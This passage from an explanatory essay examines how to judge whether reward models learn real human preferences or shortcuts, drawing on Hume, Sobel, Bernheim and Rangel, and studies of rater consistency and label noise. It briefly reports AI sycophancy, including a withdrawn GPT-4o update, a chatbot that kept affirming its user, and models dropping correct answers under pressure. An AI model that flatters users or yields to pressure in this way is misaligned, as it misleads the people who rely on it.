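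OpenAI has also sought opinions from outside the company. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies, though OpenAI says these studies do not yet reflect broad perspectives. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and that it was exploring ways to include "democratic feedback".

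These procedures give the rules different kinds of authority. A developer can decide what its product should do. A reward model that favours flattery is then defective because it doesn't produce the assistant that OpenAI set out to build. Another company could write different rules for a companion app, and the same reward model might meet them. Public consultation gives a rule some claim to represent the people it affects. Neither kind of authority shows that following the rule is better for the reader. That depends on facts and consequences, which the people who wrote the rule could get wrong.

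OpenAI accepts that expertise doesn't settle everything. It argues that even a very intelligent model could not work out the right behaviour from a short instruction to be helpful and safe, because people disagree about the values involved and intelligence alone is not enough to decide how to trade them off. Human experts can't settle those trade-offs through expertise alone either.

Written criteria also change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle questions that rest on false or unsupported premises. After such a change, raters may have to mark down an answer they would have passed a month earlier, even though nobody's taste has changed. Labels collected under the old rule would then teach a reward model something the new rule counts as a bias. Anyone who reports a bias relative to written criteria should therefore name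 the version.

The Model Spec divides authority between the company and the user. Rules about style, including tone and format, are defaults that the model may relax when the context suggests that the user wants something else. Rules about truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but the model may relax them only when the user explicitly tells it to. So the model can infer that a user who always writes short, casual messages wants short, casual answers, but it may not infer that a user who keeps stating mistaken beliefs wants agreement.

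OpenAI lists its detailed advice on expressing uncertainty among the weaker defaults, but under its stronger rule on honesty, the model should also make uncertainty clear where needed. A user's clear dislike of hedging could therefore justify fewer hedges in an answer about films, but hardly in one about drug doses.

### Facts, consequences and taste

Experts have the clearest authority over facts, especially facts that ordinary raters cannot check. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd workers without internet access two responses to each, one that corrected the mistake and explained why, and one that agreed with it convincingly. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. When they preferred the false answer in the harder cases, they were presumably trying to choose the true one, so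 their preference isn't a reason to supply the false one.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) evaluated chatbot answers for people whose partners spy on them or harass them through phones, shared accounts and other technology. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Two expert raters used guidance from established support organisations to judge whether each answer was accurate, complete and safe. The researchers believe that only survivors can say whether someone could act on the advice, so 114 survivors, rather than the experts, rated how confident they felt about following each answer and how difficult it would be.

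The experts found fault with 86 percent of the 268 answers they assessed. Many of the faults were missing warnings, such as the warning that an abuser who loses access to a phone may become more dangerous. The survivors were most confident about Aimee's advice, although its lead over Claude and GPT-4o was not statistically significant. But the experts judged 74 percent of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share. If the experts are right about the danger, the survivors' confidence is not a reason to train a model to answer like Aimee.

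The experts have a weaker claim to overrule readers on length. Completeness was one of their criteria, and they often marked answers down for leaving out useful steps or warnings. The survivors complained 71 times that answers were overwhelming, often because of their length. One said a 692-word reply had "just too many" pieces of advice. So the experts' corrections would tend to lengthen answers that some readers already found too long. The survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between the answers the experts considered perfect and the rest, but only 22 answers met that standard, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

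Both sides can have their facts right and still disagree, because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose a long answer scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for ease of use, while a short one scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the short answer wins by 2.4 to 2.3. If completeness counts double, the long answer wins by 3.2 to 3.0. A reward model that chose the long answer would therefore look biased towards length under equal weights but correct under the second weighting. Experts can estimate the individual scores and say how dangerous an omission would be, but their knowledge of spyware doesn't tell them how much effort a frightened reader should have to spend on reading.

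The survivors also knew about consequences. They raised the fear of retaliation 72 times, often with details that no outside expert could have known, such as who pays the phone bill. An expert knows what usually happens when someone changes a password or moves to a new phone plan, but a survivor may know how their own partner will react.

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) argues that some critics judge better than others. Good critics have sound sense, fine perception, practice in judging and comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. When such critics agree, he says, their verdict is the standard of taste. Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at both, until someone empties the barrel and finds an old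 key on a leather strap, which explains both tastes.

The key showed that the two tasters had detected something real and were not just expressing an opinion. Factual errors in an answer are similar evidence, since anyone who doubts the expert can look them up. The endorsements that trained raters found in emotional support are a less certain case, because a sceptic can reread the response and see the agreement but may still doubt that it is a flaw. If one expert prefers numbered steps and another prefers paragraphs, and both know that the advice is the same, there may be no fact about the text that shows either has misread it.

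Hume allows that when tastes differ because of temperament or age, neither side need be at fault. A person may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. A preference for warm or reserved answers could easily be a difference of this kind, and an expert with one temperament has no special standing to correct people with the other.

Even if experts agreed perfectly, it wouldn't be obvious why an ordinary listener who enjoys different music should care what they like. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson raised this question about ideal critics in *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2002). He answers that good critics can reliably identify works that offer more rewarding experiences than the ones people already enjoy. They have shown this by appreciating the masterpieces that have pleased people across many periods and cultures. The listener therefore has a reason of their own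 to follow the critics' advice.

This answer gives experts authority over taste only where following their taste would reward other people. That may be true of haiku, because a student who learns what practised readers enjoy could come to enjoy it too. It is less plausible for the layout of practical advice, because such advice has no canon of masterpieces and few people read it for the experience. Experts may also like features that suit their own needs. The specialists in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example prefer technical answers, perhaps because they can read jargon quickly, and their taste would be a poor standard for answers to patients.

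A reader has good reason to listen when a sleep specialist says that one of six suggestions is useless. The reader has no similar reason to defer to the specialist's preference for prose over numbered steps, unless prose would make the advice easier to follow or the reader would come to prefer it after learning more.

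## What a person would prefer on reflection as the standard

Under the reflective standard, a feature is a shortcut if a person would reject its influence on their choice after seeing it, and a real preference if they would endorse it. For example, a sleep specialist can tell a reader that one of the six suggestions in an answer is useless, but only the reader can say whether they would still choose that answer, and the standard relies on what they would say.

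A tired reader might pick a numbered list of sleep advice over the same advice in a paragraph. If a researcher showed her both versions and pointed out that only the layout differs, she would probably say she wanted something she could scan at midnight, and choose the list again. If so, her preference for the list is real, even if she hadn't noticed the layout when she first chose.

Another reader trusts an answer that states flatly that a glass of wine before bed improves sleep. He later learns that alcohol disrupts sleep, and realises he didn't check the claim because the answer sounded so confident. On reflection, he would not want the tone to have influenced him. He might still want correct answers to sound confident, so a reward model that never rewarded confidence would also go against his considered view.

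A third reader picks a 900-word answer over a 200-word one because it looks thorough, then reads two paragraphs and closes it. She may say that the length fooled her, or that she wanted the rest to be there in case the first suggestions failed. A record of what she read would look the same either way, so someone has to ask her which is true.

A reader can reject an answer without disowning the influence of a cue in it. The second reader would reject the advice about wine in any tone once he knew it was false. To isolate the effect of the tone, a researcher would need to show him a confident and a hedged version of the same claim and ask whether he wants the difference in tone to affect how much he trusts it.

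Ordinary choices depend on both the value of an answer (R) and the distortion from its cues (D), and perfect reflection would separate the two. Suppose people choose the list in 65.5 percent of matched pairs at first and in 57 percent after reflecting. The log-odds fall from 0.64 to 0.28, so 0.36 would be distortion and the remaining 0.28 a real preference. This assumes that reflection removes the distortion and changes nothing else, which both philosophers and economists have found reasons to doubt.

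### The better-informed self

Philosophers developed the idea as a theory of what is good for a person. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces it to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for them. Later defenders include Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. On a "full information" account, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and understood what each option would be like. Without that knowledge, people's actual desires can mislead them. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. In another, someone who would love pineapple has no desire to taste it.

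An informed person may want different things from an uninformed one, though. Someone who knew everything about sleep would not need six numbered steps and might prefer a dense paragraph with references. One way to handle this is to ask what the informed self would advise the uninformed self to choose. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, phrases the question as what a person's "Ideal Advisor" would have them pursue. The sleep expert might still recommend the numbered steps to her tired, less informed self.

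Rosati doubts that such an adviser has authority over the person, because a person's good has to connect with what they care about. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that the full-information account identifies people with their current motives, so it cannot properly address questions about what kind of person to be. For example, a student who likes bullet points may also wish to become someone who can follow a long argument. An adviser with her present tastes and more facts might still recommend bullet points. Beaulieu replies that such an ideal is itself one of the person's motives, so the adviser would take it into account. That seems right if the student already has the ideal, but if she acquires it only while reflecting, the result is less clearly evidence of what she wanted when she chose.

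In a 1994 paper, Sobel asked whether one informed self could compare whole lives. The writer Gwern summarises the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. A judge who lived the lives one after another would carry the experience of earlier lives into later ones, while a judge who forgot each life before starting the next would end up with separate verdicts that might conflict. Gwern replies that this is a problem only if the judge must never make a mistake. A commenter on the summary suggests accepting that two lives are incomparable if some informed selves would recommend one and some the other.

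Two answers about sleep are much easier to compare than two lives, because anyone can read both answers in a few minutes. But nobody can try both on the same bad night, and someone who has followed one answer will have new knowledge, and perhaps a new habit, when they try the other.

The philosopher David Enoch objects to correcting people's desires at all. In his example, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, every reading would be right and there would be nothing to fix. Similarly, if an answer is good because the reader wants it, Enoch would ask why anyone should correct what the reader wants. If the answer is good for some other reason, that reason is the real standard, and reflection is only a way of detecting it.

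Sobel replies that the correction is meant to give people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. That aim does not require any view about which choice is right. It also suggests a limit on what researchers should do to raters. Telling the second reader that alcohol disrupts sleep gives him a more accurate idea of the answer he chose. The first reader would not get a more accurate idea of the list from hearing that educated people prefer paragraphs, and if hearing it changed her mind, that would not show that her preference for the list was a shortcut.

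### Conditions of choice and parts of the thing chosen

Economists face a similar problem when people choose differently in situations that seem equivalent. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect what people choose but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to their welfare. Examples include the time of the choice and the way someone presents the options. They then replace the usual notion of preference with a stricter one:

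x P* y if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available

Suppose a reader chooses between a list and a paragraph in the morning and at midnight, with the list sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If she chooses the list every time, it ranks above the paragraph. If she always chooses whichever is on the left, neither ranks above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel accept this gap in the ranking rather than guess which she really prefers.

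The result depends on what counts as a condition of choice and what counts as part of an option. As one natural test, they suggest imagining that someone else chooses for the person. A car's colour means the same to its owner whoever picked it, so it is part of the option. When the owner would have chosen no longer applies if someone else chooses, so the timing is a condition of choice. They accept that analysts may draw the line differently.

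Applied to chatbot answers, the test gives these results:

| Feature | Does the reader still experience it if someone else picks the answer? | Status | What could make a choice based on it a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the left of the screen | No | Condition of choice | Nothing about the answer itself |
| Hurry while choosing | No | Condition of choice | Missing something in either answer |
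| List format | Yes | Part of the answer | Thinking the list contains more than it does |
| Confident tone | Yes | Part of the answer | Believing a false claim |
| Length | Yes, if they read it | Part of the answer | Misjudging how much they will read |

By this test, formatting is part of what the reader chooses, so a researcher cannot dismiss a preference for lists as an accident of presentation. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, makes a similar point about restaurants. Decor can change how diners experience a meal, and when it does, it belongs in the description of the option. Thoma treats a context as irrelevant when the choosers judge it irrelevant, which fits the reflective standard well. For example, a reader who listens to answers read aloud could reasonably say that the layout doesn't matter to them.

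A confident tone is also part of the answer, so the objection to it must be different. Bernheim and Rangel would set aside a choice if the person was wrong about what the options were. This may happen because people attend to only some of the options, forget relevant facts or wrongly predict the consequences of choosing. In one of their examples, someone chooses x after hearing a description of the options, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they don't want to walk in front of a car.

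The reader who trusted the advice about wine is in a similar position. He thought he was choosing sound advice, and a simple test of what he knew would have shown that he was wrong. The reader who left most of a long answer unread may have wrongly predicted what she would do with it, but the reader who chose the list knew what she was getting. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake only if it also conflicts with choices the person makes when properly informed, so a researcher would still need to see what these readers choose under better conditions.

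Bernheim and Rangel object to asking people which of their own choices should count, because this "meta-choice" is just another choice made under its own conditions. Suppose a reader prefers a full explanation in the morning and a short list at midnight. If a researcher asks her in the morning which preference to respect, she may well favour the morning one, but at midnight she might say the opposite. Asking her to choose between those two answers raises the same question again.

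So a choice does not automatically have authority because it was made later, more slowly or more often. People may understand their options best in a situation that rarely occurs. On this account, as on Sobel's, reflection matters because it corrects a misunderstanding of the options.

### Is there a considered preference to find?

Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned without error. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, discuss a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever food is displayed most prominently. They argue that the director should arrange the food to make customers better off, as the customers themselves would judge it with complete information, unlimited ability to reason and complete self-control.

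Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reply that this approach assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them, but nobody explains how the agent forms those preferences. To test the idea, they imagine a customer called Joe, who chooses cream cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but has perfect reasoning, memory and self-control, and knows every published fact. They ask whether SuperReasoner would choose any differently.

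Joe knows exactly how fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But those facts may not determine whether health or enjoyment matters more, and he still feels drawn to whichever food is at the front of the display. Infante and colleagues see no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following this inclination. So even if Joe made no errors in reasoning, his choice might depend on the display as much as before.

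They consider Bernheim and Rangel's method closely related to this approach because it also discards choices made when a person's reasoning was impaired. The objection applies less to their method, though, because it gives no ranking where the remaining choices conflict.

The critics accept that people sometimes make mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, for example, hardly anyone would deny that a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has chosen badly. The critics contrast this with an experiment in which students who already owned a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug seems a poor reason for such a large difference, but that doesn't show which valuation is wrong.

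The false claim about wine is like the energy tariff, because a fact settles the matter and the reader cares about that fact. A choice between a list and a paragraph with the same content is more like the mug or the cake. If a reader prefers the list on her phone and the paragraph on her laptop, even perfect reasoning might not favour one over the other, and she may just want different formats on different screens.

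Some defend the approach without assuming an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, bases it on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how the person reasons). Thoma also thinks it more plausible to treat corrected preferences as those a person ought to have, given everything they care about, than as preferences already inside them.

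But Thoma argues there may be no fact about what those preferences are. Someone comparing a small, tasteful flat near work with a large, tacky one near the countryside may waver from day to day. Even if rationality requires her to settle on a consistent preference, it doesn't determine which one, and her existing desires may not either. Until she settles on one, it is indeterminate which flat would serve her best. A reader who values both a quick answer and a full explanation could be in the same position. If a researcher asks her to think until she decides, she may report a preference she formed during the exercise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that people who rate AI answers often construct preferences on the spot.

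### Asking raters to reconsider

There are several practical ways to approximate reflection, and they correct different problems.

Giving raters more time removes the effect of hurry. It is inexpensive and doesn't push them toward a particular rating, but a rater who doesn't know that alcohol disrupts sleep could reread the answer for an hour and still trust it.

Help with checking facts gives raters knowledge they lack. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, raters who first marked errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely. However, help that covers only facts also draws attention to accuracy, so raters may give clarity less weight than they would want to.

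Telling raters about the cue comes closest to the definition of the standard. A researcher could show a rater both versions of an answer, say that only the layout differs, and ask whether they want the layout to count. The wording matters because people may disown anything a researcher describes as a bias. To check for this, the researcher could tell some raters about a cue that was the same in both versions. If they changed their choices about as often as the others did, the disclosure itself would explain the changes.

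**Asking again later** lets people judge an answer after they have relied on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to do this. After a user talked with a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, BITE prompted them to rate the response on several five-point scales. If they later opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, BITE showed them the original exchange and prompted them to rate the response again. An email confirming a hotel booking might lead someone to reconsider the travel advice they had received.

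Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and more than two thirds of them were about homework. Of the 182, 71 received both sets of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| Rating | Rose | Fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
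| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

On every scale, then, people mostly moved towards a less favourable view. Interviews suggest some reasons. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy based on a ChatGPT answer, and one of them replied that the policy was no longer in force. Another said that answering the same questions repeatedly had made her notice how often the chatbot affirmed what she said. She became more sceptical of its praise, which is close to disowning a cue. But a third participant raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after consulting several papers.

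The statistical evidence is weak. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, yet the p-value is 0.068. The researchers used the Wilcoxon test, and its usual approximation gives this value when four people's averages change, all in the same direction. The tests therefore probably used averages for the eight participants rather than the 71 separate conversations. Only the change in trust passed the usual 5 percent threshold, and with five separate scales, at least one would produce a result that strong by chance about a fifth of the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the findings exploratory. They acknowledge that the prompts may have encouraged more critical thinking and that hindsight bias could explain some of the changes.

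Even a large and reliable fall in trust would not show that a reward model had learned a shortcut, because the participants rated single answers rather than choosing between two. A reward model learns from the difference between answers. If trust in confident and hedged answers fell by the same 0.38 points, the gap between them would stay the same, and so might people's choices. A larger fall for confident answers than for hedged ones with the same content would be evidence against a confident tone. To test this, researchers could ask people to choose between matched answers, let them act on the advice, and then ask them to choose again.

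### Reflection in Claude's constitution

Developers can also instruct a model to consider what a user would endorse, without asking anyone to reflect. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, allows users to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who needs a working script may be happy never to learn how to write one. If the user has said they want to improve their own skills, the same reliance may not be in their interest.

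The constitution defines deception in a similar way, as trying to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. It also says that Claude should not express more or less confidence than it has. An answer that sounds surer than the evidence allows would break this rule even if the user never noticed, so the case against misleading confidence doesn't depend on predicting what anyone would prefer on reflection.

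Anthropic also wants Claude to consider users' deeper goals and long-term wellbeing, but not to assume too much about what they "really" want, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. So a user who asks for a short list should usually get one, even if Claude predicts that they would learn more from an essay.

None of this directly settles how much a reward model should favour lists or length. The passages on reliance and deception are about whether people would, on reflection, object to their relationship with the model or to how it influences them. It would be reasonable to extend this standard to formatting, but a developer would have to predict what people would prefer on reflection when most of them have never thought about bullet points. Those predictions could be wrong, and users who never hear about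 them can't correct them.

### Order, disagreement and the researcher's influence

What a person prefers on reflection may depend on the order in which they gain experience and information. Suppose one group of readers follows a list of sleep advice for a week and then learns that lists can make vague advice look organised. Another group learns this first and then follows the list. Afterwards, 70 percent of the first group still prefer the list, but only 55 percent of the second group do. If the groups were otherwise alike, the order determines whether at least 15 percent of readers still prefer the list. The share could be as high as 75 percent, because some readers might still prefer it only in the first order and others only in the second.

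Running both orders on the same people would not settle the exact figure, because they would remember the first round during the second. An experiment would need something like the forgetful judge from the debate about comparing lives. Researchers can instead borrow Bernheim and Rangel's stricter notion of preference and count a list as better for a reader only if no reasonable order of reflection would lead them to choose the paragraph. In the example, between 25 and 55 percent of readers would choose the list in both orders, and at most 30 percent would choose the paragraph in both. The reflective standard does not determine which format is better for the rest.

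People may also reach different conclusions after the same reflection. One reader may still prefer warm, encouraging answers, while another decides that the warmth was distracting. If both understand the answers correctly, neither has made an error that more reflection would be sure to correct. A reward model that scores warmth the same way for everyone would then serve one of them badly, and warmth would be a shortcut only for the reader who found it distracting.

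In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises related problems, including circularity and indeterminacy, for the view that what people should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. He concludes that, without strong assumptions about the facts, the view is poorly suited to supplying a single authoritative standard. One such assumption would be that different ways of reflecting reach the same conclusion. They probably often do when the issue is a hidden factual error, because most people want sleep advice to be true. There is less reason to expect agreement about layout and tone.

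The researcher who designs the reflection can also influence its outcome by choosing which facts to present. Lists can make vague advice look organised, but they also help tired people find the next step. A reader told only the first fact may disown a preference for a list that they might have kept if told only the second. The researcher could report either result as the reader's considered preference without having said anything false.

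Sobel describes how a careful tester would find out which ice cream someone likes best. The person would cleanse their palate between flavours, be equally hungry for each, and try them in varying orders. Not even the test's designer would know which result it was heading towards. Some of this carries over to chatbot answers. Researchers can vary the order of the answers and of the facts, and fix the procedure before seeing which cue it favours. Two teams with opposite expectations could also each write their own version of the disclosures, to see whether readers reach the same verdict with both.

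Someone still has to decide which facts about an answer are relevant enough to mention. Researchers could leave more of this decision to readers by letting them ask their own questions about each answer. But readers who ask different questions will learn different things, and a reader who never thinks to ask whether wine helps people sleep will keep trusting the answer.

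## Whether raters' choices are stable and match what they say they want

Reflection can correct a preference only if the person has one. Suppose a reader chooses sleep advice written as a list on Monday and as a paragraph on Thursday, although nothing relevant has changed. A reward model trained on Monday's label would learn to favor lists, while one trained on Thursday's would learn to favor paragraphs. If she has no preference between the two, it makes little sense to ask whether the model has exaggerated her preference. Checking whether raters choose consistently is appealing because it requires no expert or theory of what readers ought to want, but the results are hard to interpret.

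### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues borrow their approach from survey research. In the 1960s, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later researchers concluded that such people often have no opinion and answer to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four classes. Their examples come from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people around the world rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In each row of the table, one person rated the same answer more than once.

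| Class | What lies behind the response | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to a greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
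| Measurement artefact | Misreading, haste or a confusing task | An answer that only repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Agreement with a user's political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Four tests help to tell the classes apart. Researchers can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or ask about other items that involve the same value. The score for the first test is a simple share:

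temporal consistency = (1/N) × Σ 1[first response = repeated response]

Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings on a 100-point scale as the same if they are within 15 points of each other. They take low consistency on repeated items as a sign of non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences. Sensitivity to order suggests that raters settle for the first acceptable answer.

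Applying these tests still takes judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given identical answers ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference, largely by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which partly follows from that rule. The shares describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how many ratings in general lack an underlying preference.

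The typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56 percent of pairs with similar prompts. This figure may overstate how inconsistent raters are, because similar prompts can receive different answers. Of the 136 discrepant pairs that the researchers examined, only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer more.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

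Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether rewording a prompt changed its ratings with *PluriHarms* (2026), a collection in which 100 people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were. In three pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

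Such swings can cancel out when ratings are averaged. For two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app, 22 percent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, yet the average ratings were 48 and 49. For the reactor requests, the averages were 80 and 65. A model trained on the pooled ratings would therefore learn an effect of wording only from the reactor requests.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so they conclude that inconsistency biases the pooled verdict towards permissiveness.

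However, they measured this inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, not by asking people twice. They divided that variance by the variance expected in a random selection of the person's ratings. Someone who distinguishes mild privacy violations from serious ones will therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all at 95. People who rate near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

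In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when all the raters came from the more consistent half and on 11 when they all came from the less consistent half. The choice of raters matters, but these changes don't show which verdict is right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model. *PluriHarms* also reports that predictions tailored to individual raters were more accurate than consensus predictions, so some of the disagreement probably reflects lasting differences between people.

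Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of noise would not be enough, because a non-attitude contains no information about values while a constructed preference contains some, so the two need different treatment. They also argue that averaging cannot remove errors that lean in one direction. The cost is lower than it may seem, since repeating 5 percent of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect finished models.

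They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, since these persist among people who pass attention checks. But someone can pass a check and still skip half of a long answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what raters read by blurring the text and having 300 people reveal it with a mouse pointer as they compared answers. The raters were more likely to skip the later parts. They went back to a section in about half of the trials, and those who reread the answers tended to agree more with other raters. If a rater prefers a long answer without reading the end of it, they may be responding more to its length than to its content.

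### The same choice three days later

Researchers can also have people repeat a choice between two answers rather than a rating. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. When they had first called an answer much better, they favoured it again 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

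A figure of 68 percent may sound poor, but a moderately strong preference can produce it. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that choices vary. If a person picks answer A with probability p each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. The calculation ignores people who called it a tie the second time. So the retest results would be consistent with raters picking their favourite four times out of five on every pair.

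People would also agree with themselves 68 percent of the time if they had completely firm preferences on 36 percent of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, because 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Asking a third time would not separate the two explanations, since both predict three identical choices in 52 percent of cases. With four rounds, the predictions are 41 and 44 percent, so telling them apart would take a great many pairs. A retest can show how much choices vary, but it is a poor way to find out whether they vary because people have weak preferences or because they have none.

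The researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where raters had a strong preference, because slight preferences were less consistent. This gives cleaner data, but it may remove the cases where layout matters most, since raters are probably more likely to choose by layout when two answers are about equally good in content.

### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

Psychologists have also tested whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied this test to chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of the comparisons, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better.

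The participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to Venus as the morning star. The participant was then shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The detection rate doesn't show how much people's explanations varied. In 21 percent of the swapped trials, people gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer. In 34.5 percent, their reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen, although they didn't object to the swap. In another 35.5 percent, their reasons were too vague to match to either answer. Language models did the initial sorting, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, people whose reasons matched their original choice had probably based it on something in the answer.

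In ordinary data collection nobody swaps the answers and the label records the original choice, so the 91 percent of unnoticed swaps does not mean that 91 percent of preference labels are unreliable. Participants also saw only one answer when they wrote their explanation, whereas professional rating tools often keep both on the screen. The experiment is better evidence against relying on explanations that people give afterwards, since about a fifth of these explanations defended a choice the person had not made. This is a problem for researchers asking whether people, on reflection, endorse a cue's influence, because a fluent justification may have little to do with the original choice.

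Language models would not be an easy replacement for human raters. When Wu falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always corrected the error. But when Wu correctly described their choice and pressed them to reconsider, the median model abandoned it 91 percent of the time.

### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu then swapped a random share of the labels in a public collection of 160,800 pairs and trained reward models on the result. A short calculation shows what to expect. If people prefer a list with probability P and a share s of the labels is reversed at random, the labels favour the list with probability

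s + (1 − 2s)P

Randomly reversing 10 percent of the Skywork labels lowers the preference for lists from 65.5 to 62.4 percent, and reversing 30 percent lowers it to 56.2 percent. The score gap that the model learns shrinks from 0.64 to 0.51 and then to 0.25. Random errors therefore weaken a preference for lists without reversing it or creating a new one.

In the experiment, swapping 10 percent of labels lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30 percent lowered it by 4.5. An accuracy test would hardly reveal the damage, because the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. For a small model, the gap halved when about 16 percent of labels were wrong, and for a larger one it halved at about 33 percent.

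When Wu reversed the choices in the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the model lost nearly all of what it would otherwise have learned. It kept most of it when the reversals were in the 30 percent with the largest gaps. The retest suggests that people also change their minds more often in close cases. But Wu reversed every close pair, whereas people in the retest repeated even their slight preferences more often than not.

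After Wu randomly swapped half the labels, they contained no information about what people preferred, yet the reward model's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length. The scores were all close to zero, but best-of-N sampling depends only on their order. The raters' preferences or mistakes could not have produced this correlation, so a reward model can have a length bias that no analysis of its raters would explain. The bias here presumably came from the way the model processes text.

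### What people say they want and what they reward

Even a consistent rater may reward something other than what they say they value. Chen and colleagues examined this in PRISM, using 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people. Before talking with any chatbot, participants rated how important several qualities were to them, including factuality, creativity, safety and helpfulness. Each conversation began with a prompt that as many as four models answered, and participants scored all of the replies.

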